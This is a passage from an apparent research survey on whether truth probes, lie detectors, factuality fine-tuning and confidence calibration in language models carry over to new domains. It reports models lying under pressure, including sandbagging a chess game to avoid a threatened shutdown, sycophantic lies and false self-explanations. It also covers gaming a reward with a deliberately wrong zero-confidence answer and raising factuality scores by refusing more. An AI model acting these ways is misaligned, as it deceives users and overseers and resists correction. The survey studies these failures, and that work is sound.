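However, a small λ doesn't prove that the domains share a signal. Suppose one activation is 1 for true statements about history, −1 for false ones, and 0 for anything about medicine. Another activation does the same for medicine and is 0 for history. A probe that adds the two is perfect in both domains, so λ is 0 even though the domains share no signal. If truth about law appears in a third activation, this probe will be no better than chance on law.

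In the seven-task experiment, Azizian and colleagues trained a separate probe for each task and added up the weights. The summed probe did about as well as a probe trained on all seven tasks together, so the jointly trained probe could be a combination of task-specific rules.

Ying and colleagues looked for general and local signals by removing them in stages. They trained a probe on all domains, deleted its direction from the activations, and trained another on what remained. After five rounds they did the same for smaller groups of domains, and finally for each domain alone. The directions from the single-domain probes were accurate in their own domain but close to chance in the others, so some signals are purely local.

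In a separate experiment, the researchers deleted all the information a linear probe could use to recognise one type of truth, then retrained probes on the other types. The retrained probes were still perfect in their own domains, but they transferred to only some of the others and failed completely on the rest. A model fitted to estimate how much the domains share assigned the most capacity to signals common to three to six domains. This favours the intermediate view over a single truth direction or entirely separate ones.

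It is unclear whether the most general directions are signals in their own right or, as Ying and colleagues suggest they may be, sums of local ones. Testing a pooled probe on a domain outside its training mixture would help decide, because only a shared signal should carry over. Ying and colleagues tested their pooled probe on new examples from domains in the mixture.

### A better measure of similarity between probes

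The cosine treats every dimension of the activations equally, but a dimension that barely varies can hardly affect a probe's ranking. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the comparison by how much the activations vary in the test data:

similarity(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

Here a and b are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much each activation varies and how they vary together. If all activations varied independently and by the same amount, this would equal the ordinary cosine between a and b.

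Cosine similarity and variance-weighted similarity can disagree sharply. Suppose two activations vary independently, with variances of 100 and 1, and one probe gives them weights of 1 and 3 while another gives them weights of 1 and −3. The probes' cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they appear to point in nearly opposite directions. Their weighted similarity is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83. The first activation accounts for most of the variance in both probes' scores, so they rank statements in much the same order.

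Across pairs of datasets, the weighted similarity explained 98 per cent of the variation in transfer AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine. Llama's activations have 8,192 dimensions, but the researchers estimate that the data effectively vary along fewer than 100. The rest add noise that can hide real agreement between probes. This undermines the geometric evidence for orthogonality, which relied on the ordinary cosine, but those probes still transferred badly.

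The 98 per cent figure is less remarkable than it sounds, because the weighted similarity equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements. The probe trained on the test domain ranks those statements almost perfectly, so any probe whose scores correlate strongly with its scores must also rank them well.

For the same reason, developers cannot use the measure to predict transfer to questions that nobody can check. Calculating it requires a probe trained on labeled data from the target, and a developer with those labels could measure the AUROC directly.

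### Before and after training as an assistant

Ying and colleagues also trained probes on four of the five types of truth, leaving out ethics, and tested them on sycophantic lies in several pairs of models, each made up of a base model and the chat model produced by training it as an assistant. The AUROC was 0.74 in both the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama base models, but 0.59 and 0.62 in their chat versions. Two pairs of Qwen models showed the same pattern, but only when the researchers constrained the probes' weights more strongly.

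They suggest that this change may explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. So far the evidence shows only that assistant training changes both the activations and the behaviour. The result is still a warning for developers who train a detector once and keep using it, because later training can change the relationship between domains that the detector depends on.

### Layers, instructions and harder questions

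Changing the wording can matter as much as changing the subject. Poulis and colleagues compared activations for bare statements with activations for the same statements preceded by "Is the following correct?" For simple facts about cities, the truth directions in the two formats were almost at right angles, as measured by ordinary cosine similarity. The AUROC of probes trained on the bare statements also fell sharply in some layers when the probes were tested on the question format.

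The added question also improved some transfer. A probe trained on two-operation sums such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48" transferred weakly to facts about cities when the model read bare statements. With an instruction to judge correctness, its mean AUROC on those facts was 0.96. The instruction may lead the model to assess whether each statement is correct and represent the result in a similar way for both subjects, which a bare statement does not call for.

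Transfer to harder questions was much worse. Poulis and colleagues used the same facts about cities but made the model count, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The activations therefore contained a signal that the probe trained on shorter lists mostly missed.

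Sums with three operations posed a different problem, because even a probe trained on them scored only 0.59 on new ones when the prompt asked whether the sum was correct. A linear probe could barely distinguish correct sums from incorrect ones, so λ in the bound was large and no choice of training domain could have produced good transfer.

The distinction matters because developers want to train on questions that people can check and use the model on harder ones. The experiments covered only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and the harder statements were also longer, so length may explain some of the decline. But the experiments do separate difficulty from subject, since a model that can locate Munich and Dortmund has all the facts it needs to count them.

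### Leaving a dataset out of the pool

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, found that probes trained on TruthfulQA alone had an average AUROC between 0.39 and 0.66 on science questions, common-sense questions and factual claims. When the researchers pooled three datasets for training and tested on a fourth, the averages rose to between 0.73 and 0.91 for five instruction-tuned models. The average for Mistral 7B rose from 0.39 to 0.81. The averages for three small GPT-2 models hardly improved.

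This seems to contradict the seven-task study, in which a probe's training on six tasks did not carry over to the seventh. One difference is that Cho and colleagues tested probes on right and wrong answers they gave the model to read, while Azizian and colleagues tested probes on answers the model had written itself. On common-sense questions, a detector built by Cho and colleagues scored 0.96 on supplied answers but only 0.69 on answers the model had chosen.

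The choice of test datasets may also have improved the cross-domain averages. Cho and colleagues left out HaluEval because its format is very different. The TruthfulQA probes scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on it, although probes trained on HaluEval itself were nearly perfect. Excluding it is reasonable for studying a change of subject, but the improved averages are then little evidence of how well the probes handle a change of format.

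They also improved transfer by reducing Qwen2-7B's activations to the five directions most closely related to correctness in TruthfulQA. The probe's AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.64 on science questions and from 0.47 to 0.61 on common-sense questions. Using fewer directions makes the hypothesis class smaller, which can lower the divergence term in the bound.

### Lie detectors trained on a model's own lies

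Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues, found that lie detectors fail to generalise across types of lie. Hopkins and colleagues wondered whether artificial training data were to blame, since a statement that researchers supply isn't a lie by the model. They collected lies that open-weight models told of their own accord under pressure in 12 settings, and gathered about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families.

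Some settings came from MASK. In a chess setting, the model chose a worse move after reading in its prompt that it would be shut down and deleted if it played too well. Other settings tested whether models changed their answers to please a user or gave false explanations of how they reached an answer.

The researchers identified possible lies as in MASK, by comparing answers under pressure with neutral ones. GPT-5 then reviewed each case, with access to the correct answer and details of the set-up, and changed about 25 per cent of the labels. The final labels are still uncertain: a human annotator who checked about ten cases of each type agreed with GPT-5 on all the sycophantic ones but only seven in ten of the false explanations.

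Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned models from Google's Gemma 3 family to answer the question "Did you lie?" The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on types of lie included in the training, but levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75 on held-out types, only slightly better than asking a model that hadn't been fine-tuned. Neither longer training nor combining more datasets closed the gap. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples.

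Transfer depended on how similar the settings looked. A detector trained on cases where a model denied being able to draw with text characters also worked on the chess setting, since in both the model falsely claims it can't do something. Detectors trained on other types of lie almost never recognised such cases. Training on factual lies didn't help with role-play, even though both types of example came from MASK.

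The much larger Qwen3-235B scored 0.98 to 0.99 with no special training when the researchers asked it about the lies. Most of these lies are therefore recognisable from the transcript, although some transcripts make this easy because they include an instruction to lie.

### Three explanations for the failed transfer

Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model may have no access to the cause of its own answer. In one setting, they marked the correct option with a star in several examples, then put the star beside a wrong option. The model chose the starred option and justified it without mentioning the star. If the process that writes the explanation has no information about the star's influence, training cannot teach the model to report it. They support this with the finding that models were better at judging a transcript as an outside observer than at answering for themselves. Detectors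 trained on these false explanations also missed some of them.

Another proposed explanation is that some responses labelled as lies were not planned to mislead. An unsure model may change its answer only because of the prompt's wording. When GPT-5 reviewed the labels in one sycophancy setting, where the models judged text presented as their own, it changed 46 per cent of them. A detector trained on such labels could learn to detect agreement instead of lying.

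The last explanation is that a model's beliefs may change with the role it plays. If so, the detector is learning to recognise a change of context.

Under all three explanations, the 12 settings may have nothing in common beyond the label "lie". If so, the poor transfer reflects the breadth of the label more than the model's honesty. But the settings cover much of what worries people about dishonest models, so a detector that needs examples of each would have limited use as a safeguard.

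### Why pooling helped some detectors and not others

The results from Ying and colleagues' pooled probes and Hopkins and colleagues' fine-tuned detectors appear to conflict on whether varied training data help. Much of the conflict disappears when we separate tests on kinds of data included in training from tests on kinds left out. Decimals in the table are AUROCs.

| Study | What the detector judges | Kind included in training | Kind left out |
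|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Supplied answers | 79% accuracy | 69% accuracy |
| Azizian and colleagues | The model's own answers | Slightly below a dedicated probe | Well below a dedicated probe |
| Cho and colleagues | Supplied answers | 0.87–0.93 | 0.73–0.91 |
| Ying and colleagues | Supplied statements and the model's own lies | High in every domain | Not tested |
| Hopkins and colleagues | The model's own lies | 0.95 | 0.70–0.75 |

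The third column's results for Cho and colleagues come from probes trained only on the test dataset. Every study that tried both kinds of test found a drop. The recovery that Ying and colleagues report corresponds to the fine-tuned detectors' 0.95, not their 0.70 to 0.75.

More varied training helped with supplied answers to question sets left out of training, but not with types of lie left out of training. This could be because question sets resemble one another more than types of lie do, or because supplied answers give a cleaner signal than a model's own words.

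Fine-tuning may also be part of the reason, since it can change any part of the model, while a linear probe can only choose weights. Liu and colleagues' results make this less likely. They fine-tuned a whole model to judge answers, and it transferred worse than a probe after training on one kind of task. After training on 14 kinds, it transferred better than a probe, with 78 per cent accuracy.

### A readable signal may not affect the answer

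Researchers test whether a model uses the information a probe extracts by adding a truth direction to the model's activations as it runs and checking whether its answers change. This technique is called steering.

Ying and colleagues tested steering in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured how steering changed the model's preference between them. On average, local directions raised the odds of the correct answer by about 5 per cent, while the general direction lowered them by about 7 per cent. The local direction for sycophancy lowered the odds even more.

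These effects were small, and they mostly strengthened or weakened answers the model already favoured. The test also gave some local directions an advantage, since most local directions came from factual datasets and the questions were factual. Still, the direction that worked best for detection across domains made factual answers slightly worse, which weakens the case for using one adjustment to make a model honest everywhere.

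Cho and colleagues found a clearer effect within a single domain. They derived a direction from 200 TruthfulQA questions and used it to steer Qwen2-7B on the other 617. The model got 61 per cent of answers wrong when steered most strongly away from correctness and 52 per cent wrong when steered most strongly towards it, while random directions made almost no difference. They did not test whether a direction from one dataset improves answers in another, which would matter most for transfer.

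They also deleted the correctness direction from the activations, after which linear probes did no better than chance. They describe this as showing that the direction is necessary, but it shows only that the probes need it. They did not test whether the model needs it to answer correctly.

*Rift*, the small study whose deception probe transferred perfectly between subjects, also reports that steering failed. In eight attempts each, adding a deception direction to honest responses produced incoherent text, and subtracting it from deceptive ones never restored the true answer.

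The sycophantic answers show the same gap without any steering. A probe trained on them separated Llama's sycophantic answers from its honest ones with an AUROC above 0.95, so the information was in the activations even when the model gave the user's answer.

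## Factuality training tested on unfamiliar subjects

Factuality training changes a model's answers. One method removes claims that failed a check from biographies, then fine-tunes the model on what is left. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) instead trains a model on pairs of answers to prefer the one with the better factuality score. This improved accuracy by at least 23 per cent on biographies and 12 per cent on medical questions, compared with ordinary chat models and with methods that adjust how a model picks its words.

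Training on biographies cannot teach a model what a drug does. If it improves answers about drugs, it must have changed how the model selects the claims it makes.

### Which claims to train on

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* compares several ways to build the training data. The text can come from Wikipedia or from the model itself. Either a small language model checks each claim against a Wikipedia article, or a probe checks it using the model's own activations. The researchers tried these methods on 7,207 people, 2,257 plots of books and films, and 500 medical terms. Because length affects factuality, they kept the number of claims per topic the same across methods.

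The table shows how Mistral-7B did on biographies of people who were not in the training data.

| Training text | How claims were chosen | Correct claims |
|---|---|---|
| No factuality training | – | 29.6% |
| Wikipedia | All assumed correct | 54.9% |
| Wikipedia | Probe | 66.9% |
| Model's own | At random | 53.4% |
| Model's own | Wikipedia check | 69.5% |
| Model's own | Probe | 76.6% |

The most accurate text did not produce the most accurate model. The researchers treat everything in the Wikipedia text as correct, whereas only 86 per cent of the claims that Mistral's probe accepted were correct. Yet training on the model's own writing, filtered by the probe, came first for all three models and all three subjects. (For Llama-2 on plots, it led the Wikipedia check by only 0.1 points.)

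One weakness is that the same checker labelled the probe's training data and graded the final answers. It agrees with human labels on 83 per cent of claims, so the model may partly have learned to write claims that this checker accepts.

### Training on one subject and testing on another

The researchers then tested Mistral and Llama-2 on the subjects that each model had not trained on. The table gives the percentage of correct claims after each model trained on its own writing, filtered by the probe.

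| Model and test subject | Untrained | Trained on biographies | Trained on plots | Trained on medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, biographies | 29.6 | 76.6 | 68.6 | 56.8 |
| Mistral, plots | 13.6 | 59.7 | 70.9 | 54.1 |
| Mistral, medical terms | 34.6 | 53.6 | 52.0 | 68.8 |
| Llama-2, biographies | 31.6 | 65.9 | 55.2 | 49.2 |
| Llama-2, plots | 47.4 | 53.2 | 59.2 | 46.4 |
| Llama-2, medical terms | 33.2 | 49.2 | 45.2 | 65.1 |

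When Mistral was tested on biographies, training on plots gave 83 per cent of the improvement that training on biographies gave, and training on medical terms gave 58 per cent. Training on the test subject itself always worked best. Across both kinds of check, factuality rose in 22 of the 24 comparisons where the training and test subjects differed.

Both failures occurred when Llama-2 was trained on medical terms and tested on plots. Factuality fell from 47.4 to 46.4 per cent with the probe, well within the variation between runs, and to 38.2 per cent with the Wikipedia check. The medical set was by far the smallest, and the researchers did not equalise the length of training passages across subjects, so medicine itself may not be a poor subject to train on.

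The tests on the three subjects are also fairly similar. They all use reference texts from Wikipedia and ask for a passage of prose, so the format barely changes, and none of them gives the model an incentive to lie.

### How much of the gain is caution

Mistral makes about 63 claims per biography before factuality training. After training on plots, it makes 14 and refuses 45 per cent of requests. Refusals don't count towards the factuality score, so a model can raise its score by declining to write about the most obscure people. The plot-trained model's score of 68.6 per cent in the table therefore looks better than it is. The model trained on medical terms scored only 56.8 per cent, but it answered nearly all requests.

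The next table gives the percentage of requests that each model refused.

| Model and test subject | Untrained | Trained on biographies | Trained on plots | Trained on medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, biographies | 1.2 | 29.3 | 44.5 | 3.1 |
| Mistral, plots | 0.0 | 2.5 | 32.2 | 0.7 |
| Mistral, medical terms | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 18.3 |
| Llama-2, biographies | 0.0 | 11.9 | 44.6 | 32.4 |
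| Llama-2, plots | 0.0 | 0.5 | 7.4 | 14.7 |
| Llama-2, medical terms | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 17.5 |

After training on biographies, Mistral refused 29 per cent of requests for biographies, but almost no requests about plots and none about medicine. It seems to have learned to apologise only for unfamiliar names. Training on plots had a wider effect, since both models then refused more biographies than plots. Refusals can't explain all the gains, because Mistral's factuality on medical terms rose by 19 points after training on biographies, even though it refused no medical requests.

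Length matters more. Multiplying the reported averages gives a rough count of correct and unsupported claims per request, with refusals counted as no claims.

| Model and test subject | Trained on | Correct claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, biographies | Plots | 18 → 5 | 44 → 2 |
| Mistral, medical terms | Biographies | 23 → 13 | 43 → 11 |
| Mistral, plots | Biographies | 1 → 6 | 9 → 4 |
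| Llama-2, plots | Biographies | 10 → 7 | 11 → 6 |
| Llama-2, plots | Medical terms | 10 → 4 | 11 → 4 |

In most cases the model dropped many correct claims, but it dropped more unsupported ones. Dropping claims at random would shorten the output without changing the share of claims that are correct, so a rise in factuality means that the model dropped a larger share of its unsupported claims than of its correct ones.

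Mistral's plot summaries are the best evidence that caution isn't the whole explanation. After training on biographies, the model still wrote about ten claims per summary and rarely refused, but it got four times as many claims right. However, untrained Mistral's results on plots are odd. It wrote six times as many claims about people as about plots, and untrained Llama-2 was far more accurate on the same plots. The refusal test relies on a first-person pronoun in the opening sentence, so it would miss an answer such as "There is no well-known film with that title". If untrained Mistral often answered like that, its low score would make the gain from training look larger than it was.

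To control for caution, the researchers used a random filter that shortens the training passages without regard to truth. It raised Mistral's factuality on biographies from 29.6 to 53.4 per cent, about half the full gain. But the filter isn't entirely random, because it keeps as many claims about each topic as the strictest recipe does. The model therefore still learns to say more about topics it knows well and to refuse those where no claim passed.

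In 11 of the 12 cross-subject results with the probe, the model beat one trained on randomly chosen claims about the test subject itself. This suggests that more than brevity carried over. A cleaner control would be to train on random claims about plots and test on biographies, but the researchers do not report one.

Counting claims also doesn't measure how vague they are. After training on biographies, Mistral produced answers such as "Gregor Wentzel was born and is known for his work". Two annotators rated 100 of its biographies, and only 37 received full marks for detail from both. The probe encourages vagueness because it tends to accept short claims like "Raumer published books" and reject specific ones like his professorship at Halle. Learning to make claims that are true of almost anyone would improve factuality scores on any subject.

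*Factuality on Demand* (2026) lets users adjust the trade-off between accuracy and detail by fine-tuning a model to meet a factuality level stated in the prompt. Researchers could use the same idea to test transfer. If two models are equally accurate but one gives more correct detail, that model selects its claims better. If training on another subject only makes a model say less, its answers should be no more informative than those of a model without that training, adjusted to the same accuracy.

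### Wider training sets and other formats

In *Mask-DPO*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on 8,046 questions about 2,682 topics. The model learned from pairs of its own answers, and the method ignored false sentences in the better answer and true sentences in the worse one. On biographies, which were not in the training data, factuality rose from 30.3 to 39.4 per cent.

The average biography lost about 5 correct claims and 16 false ones. Cutting the same number at random would have removed about 7 correct claims and 14 false ones, so the model chose only somewhat better than chance. On new topics from the training collection, the score rose from 49 to 78 per cent according to the judge that had selected the training data. On an independent measure, it rose only from 19.4 to 25.6 per cent.

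Covering more topics helped more than asking more questions about each one. With a third of the data, training on one question on each of 2,682 topics gave a score of 69 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for three questions on each of 894 topics. Training on topics that the model itself represented as similar to the test topics also helped, giving 73 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for dissimilar ones. When the researchers measured similarity with a different model, the difference was less than one percentage point, so a person's idea of which subjects are similar may be a poor guide.

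Gu and colleagues also argue that training changed the model's knowledge and not just its style. They sampled up to 256 answers per question and kept the best one. With 256 samples, the trained model scored 94 per cent and the original scored 81. They say that the gap does not gradually close, but the gap shrank from 23 points with one sample to 13 with 256. The score is also the share of sentences that are correct, which favours a cautious model regardless of the number of samples.

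Results are worse when the format changes. *Beyond Under-Alignment* (2024) trained Llama-3-8B on biographies with several preference-learning methods. The methods improved factuality on new biographies, but nearly all did poorly on questions that were about open-ended topics, had false premises or needed a short phrase as the answer.

In *Self-Memory Alignment*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that gains on one factuality task can come with losses on another. They trained Qwen2-7B with three earlier methods that use open-ended requests such as biographies. All three lowered its accuracy on short factual questions and on spotting hallucinations by up to 3 points, but raised its score on a set of Chinese trick questions by about 4 points.

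The trade-off was much larger when they trained another model, Baichuan1, to copy short reference answers written by GPT-4. Its accuracy on short factual questions rose from 48 to 56 per cent, but its average across six benchmarks fell by 10 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute such losses to the answers' unfamiliar, clipped style.

Their own method trains on pairs of right and wrong answers that the model itself gives to short questions from 21 fields. It improved Qwen2 on all seven benchmarks they used. They attribute the improvement to using questions with one definite answer, but the training set also covers many subjects, and Gu and colleagues' results suggest that this variety alone would help.

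### Facts the model does not already know

Wikipedia was not the best training material, even though its text is accurate. *FLAME* (2024) reports a similarly surprising result. A model wrote more factual biographies when it could look things up, but fine-tuning on those biographies produced a less factual model. Fine-tuning on biographies the model wrote without looking anything up worked better.

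In *From Parameters to Prompts*, Gong, Huang and Liang (2025) measured how far the harm from training on unfamiliar facts spreads. They trained one copy of a model on facts it could already produce with a suitable prompt, and another on facts it could not. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B when training stopped early. Similarity measures how close each set of questions is to the original test set.

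| Test questions | Similarity | Trained on known facts | Trained on unknown facts | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test set | – | 40.3% | 28.3% | 12.1 |
| Others from the same collection | 0.86 | 39.0% | 30.0% | 9.0 |
| PopQA, also about entities | 0.82 | 32.6% | 28.2% | 4.4 |
| MMLU, exam questions | 0.55 | 67.1% | 66.1% | 0.9 |

The harm persists on nearby questions and almost vanishes on distant ones. But MMLU is also multiple-choice, so the model only has to recognise the right answer. Some of the harm may have disappeared because of the format rather than the distance between subjects.

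The model had not permanently lost most of these facts. When Gong and colleagues added examples to the prompt, the score of the copy trained on unknown facts rose from 28 to 42 per cent on the original test set, and the gap shrank from 12 points to 2.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for why the harm is local. They trained a small Qwen model on 8,000 facts it could already recall and 8,000 it couldn't. Its accuracy on other facts it could recall before training peaked at 93 per cent, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new ones. Without the new facts, there was no such fall.

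To find the cause, the researchers invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some places had names built from real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers. After training on a million invented facts, accuracy on real places dropped by 39 points when the invented places had realistic names, but by no more than 4 when they had random identifiers. With 10,000 facts, the loss rose steadily from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the names became more like real ones.

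They attribute the loss to interference. A model represents similar names in similar ways, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer about Milan towards Greece. A penalty for departing from the model's earlier outputs reduced the loss in the first experiment from 15 points to 2, and the model still learned the new facts.

Kaplan and colleagues present this as evidence against a behavioural explanation, in which training on unknown facts teaches a model to answer whether or not it knows. The random identifiers were just as unknown as the invented names, yet training on them did little damage. This evidence is convincing for facts the model forgets. But the experiment tested only questions the model had originally answered correctly, so it couldn't detect whether the model had become more willing to guess about things it had never known. Such a habit might spread much further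 than interference between similar names.

Specialist models give some reason to worry about this. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026) compared models fine-tuned on scientific literature with the general models they were built from, across five fields. As a group, the scientific models made fewer supportable claims and cited fewer real papers. They assigned lower probabilities to their own words but used more assertive language.

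Results varied between pairs, and some differences were tiny. About the same share of claims was supported for the large SciTulu model (65.5 per cent) as for the model it was based on (65.6 per cent), but its score for real citations fell from 0.30 to 0.18. Training on true text about a subject evidently doesn't teach a model to avoid claims it is unsure of.

### Knowledge stays behind, but a policy can move

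A policy of asserting only what one knows could carry over from plots to politicians. The two subjects need no facts in common, because the model would apply the policy to knowledge it already has. But a model that has become more reluctant to answer on every subject can look much the same. To distinguish the two cases, researchers need questions the model can answer as well as questions it can't.

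Yang and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 on 8,000 trivia questions, replacing its answers with a statement that it didn't know on questions it nearly always got wrong. They then asked it 1,000 questions about scientific papers from 2023, which it could not know about, and 1,000 questions it had already answered correctly.

| Version | Refused unknowable questions | Refused known questions | Correct on known questions |
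|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Only told that it may admit ignorance | 28.9% | 1.5% | 96.8% |
| Trained to admit ignorance | 34.2% | 8.0% | 95.9% |
| Also trained to say how sure it is | 79.9% | 3.6% | 96.8% |
| Trained on the correct answer to every question | 0% | 0% | 87.7% |

The version that also stated its confidence refused most of the unknowable questions and few of the known ones. General caution would have increased refusals on both sets, so a selective policy carried over from trivia. Plain refusal training did barely better than an instruction in the prompt, and it made the model refuse more questions it could answer. Training on correct answers to every question, including those beyond the model's knowledge, lowered its score by 12 points on facts it already knew.

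Results on a third set, of ordinary search questions, make it less likely that the model learned to refuse questions about scientific papers only because they sound difficult. On this set, the version with verbal confidence refused 51 per cent of the questions it couldn't answer and 14 per cent of those it could, so the policy still worked, though much less reliably.

Whether truthfulness carries over also depends heavily on the training method. *KARL* (2026), which proposes rewarding a model for refusing questions beyond its knowledge, trained models with several rival methods on one question set, then tested them on different questions from general trivia, biomedicine and science exams. The rival methods either lost a lot of accuracy or failed to reduce hallucination. In some training runs, the model soon refused every question.

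Even a well-learned policy needs a signal of which facts the model has learned, and the truth probes suggest that such signals are only partly shared between subjects. The policy can only produce refusals on a subject the model has learned nothing about. If the model has absorbed a popular medical myth, the signal may be strong but wrong, and a model that asserts only what the signal marks as true will repeat the myth.

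## Whether calibration transfers

A model can express doubt crudely by declining to answer, or more precisely by stating how likely each answer is to be right. The second skill can carry over to a new domain in two senses. The model's confidence may still rank right answers above wrong ones, and its percentages may still match how often it is right. If the model is less accurate in the new domain, its percentages can stop matching even when the ranking is unaffected.

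### How a drop in accuracy breaks calibration

Suppose a model states 90 per cent confidence in half its answers and 50 per cent in the other half. In the source domain, it gets 90 per cent of the first half right and 50 per cent of the second, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0 and its overall accuracy is 70 per cent. It states 90 per cent confidence in 64 per cent of its right answers and 17 per cent of its wrong ones.

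The questions in the target domain are harder, and overall accuracy falls to 30 per cent. If the signal behaves as before, 64 per cent of right answers and 17 per cent of wrong ones still come with high confidence. The table gives the result for 1,000 answers in each domain.

| | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source, 90% confidence | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| Source, 50% confidence | 250 | 250 | 50% |
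| Target, 90% confidence | 193 | 117 | 62% |
| Target, 50% confidence | 107 | 583 | 16% |

The model's average confidence falls from 70 to 62 per cent, but its accuracy falls by 40 points, so the ECE rises from 0 to about 0.32. The AUROC is 0.74 in both domains because it doesn't depend on the proportion of right answers.

Moving to the target domain multiplies the odds of being right by the same factor at every confidence level, (3/7)/(7/3) = 9/49. Odds of 9 to 1 become about 1.65 to 1, and even odds become about 0.18 to 1. This is why Wald and colleagues' theorem linking calibration to invariance requires the share of true claims to be the same in every domain.

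Something similar happens with real models. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) used the average probability a model gave to the words of its own solution as a confidence score. They tested this on three sets of arithmetic word problems, including GSMHard, which resembles the standard GSM8K set but has much larger numbers.

| Llama-3.1-8B on | Accuracy | ECE |
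|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.4% | 0.053 |
| SVAMP | 82.7% | 0.057 |
| GSMHard | 35.0% | 0.457 |

Calibration hardly changed when the model was tested on a different collection of problems that it answered with the same accuracy. Switching to larger numbers lowered accuracy by 47 points and raised calibration error by 40 points, so the model's average confidence must have barely changed.

Researchers have known for some time that a model can rank its answers well and still be poorly calibrated. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict whether they would get a question right. The predictions partly generalised to new tasks, but they were poorly calibrated there. Lin, Hilton and Evans got better results between more similar tasks in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022). Their model learned to state its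 confidence about some kinds of arithmetic and stayed moderately calibrated on others.

### Corrections, probes and scoring rules

The easiest way to improve calibration is to correct the model's scores without changing the model. Developers collect some answers, check which are correct, and fit a curve from the raw score to the observed accuracy. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters. Isotonic regression fits any curve that never goes down. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw outputs by a constant before they are converted to probabilities, which usually makes the probabilities less extreme. Platt scaling and isotonic regression don't reverse the order of two answers, so they can't move a correct answer above a wrong one that the original score ranked higher.

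Another option is a probe trained to predict whether the model's answer is right. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, found that on factual questions, such probes had an ECE about 0.18 lower and an AUROC about 0.1 higher than open models' stated confidence.

Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train the model itself to state its chance of being right more accurately. The model attempts each problem many times, and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. This works only if the reward is highest when the model states its real chance of being right. A scoring rule with this property is called proper.

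The Brier score is the most common one. It is the squared gap between the stated confidence p and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the real chance of being right is q, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

If p is the stated probability of an event and q is its true probability, the expected squared penalty is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term doesn't depend on p, so stating p = q minimises the penalty. When q is 0.7, stating 70 per cent gives an expected penalty of 0.21, while stating 100 per cent gives 0.30. The plain gap |p − outcome| rewards exaggeration, although it looks just as reasonable. Under that penalty, stating 70 per cent gives an expected 0.42, while stating 100 per cent gives 0.30.

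If the Brier score is the only reward, a model can get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Damani and colleagues' *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) therefore introduces RLCR, which combines the Brier score with the usual reward for a right answer. If the reward is 1 for a right answer minus the Brier penalty, a model that states its real confidence q has an expected reward of q − q(1 − q) = q². This rises with q, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its real confidence.

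But the proof covers only the questions used in training. A model trained on mathematics could earn the best possible reward by learning which kinds of equation it tends to get wrong, and that would not help it judge its answers about history.

### From mathematics to factual questions

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters on 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. The model gives one confidence before it starts reasoning and another after it has answered. *CALIBER* scores both by squared error, the first against the model's success rate over its attempts at the problem and the second against whether this particular attempt succeeded.

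They tested the second number on new mathematics problems, GPQA (graduate-level science, multiple choice), TriviaQA, and SimpleQA, whose short factual questions these models nearly always got wrong. They also ran several rival methods from the same starting point. The table gives the ECE for the larger model, with CALIBER's AUROC and accuracy in the last two rows.

| | Mathematics | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
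|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.137 | 0.248 | 0.298 | 0.887 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.162 | 0.400 | 0.418 | 0.942 |
| RLCR | 0.029 | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.437 |
| CALIBER | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.111 | 0.399 |
| CALIBER's AUROC | 0.797 | 0.731 | 0.857 | 0.673 |
| CALIBER's accuracy | 82% | 58% | 57% | 5% |

The scoring rule improved calibration everywhere, including on subjects unrelated to mathematics, while ordinary training for right answers made it worse. Calibration on SimpleQA was still very poor, with an ECE of 0.4, but a fall in accuracy from 82 to 5 per cent is a very severe test.

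The opening example gives a way to estimate how much of the remaining error comes from the drop in accuracy alone. For a calibrated model, the Brier score divided by the error rate equals the average confidence in wrong answers. For CALIBER's larger model on mathematics, this is 0.115/0.183, or about 63 per cent. A similar calculation gives 86 per cent for right answers. If both averages had stayed the same on SimpleQA, the model's mean confidence there would have been 64 per cent and its ECE 0.59.

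| CALIBER's ECE | Expected from lower accuracy alone | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 30B model, GPQA | 0.18 | 0.03 |
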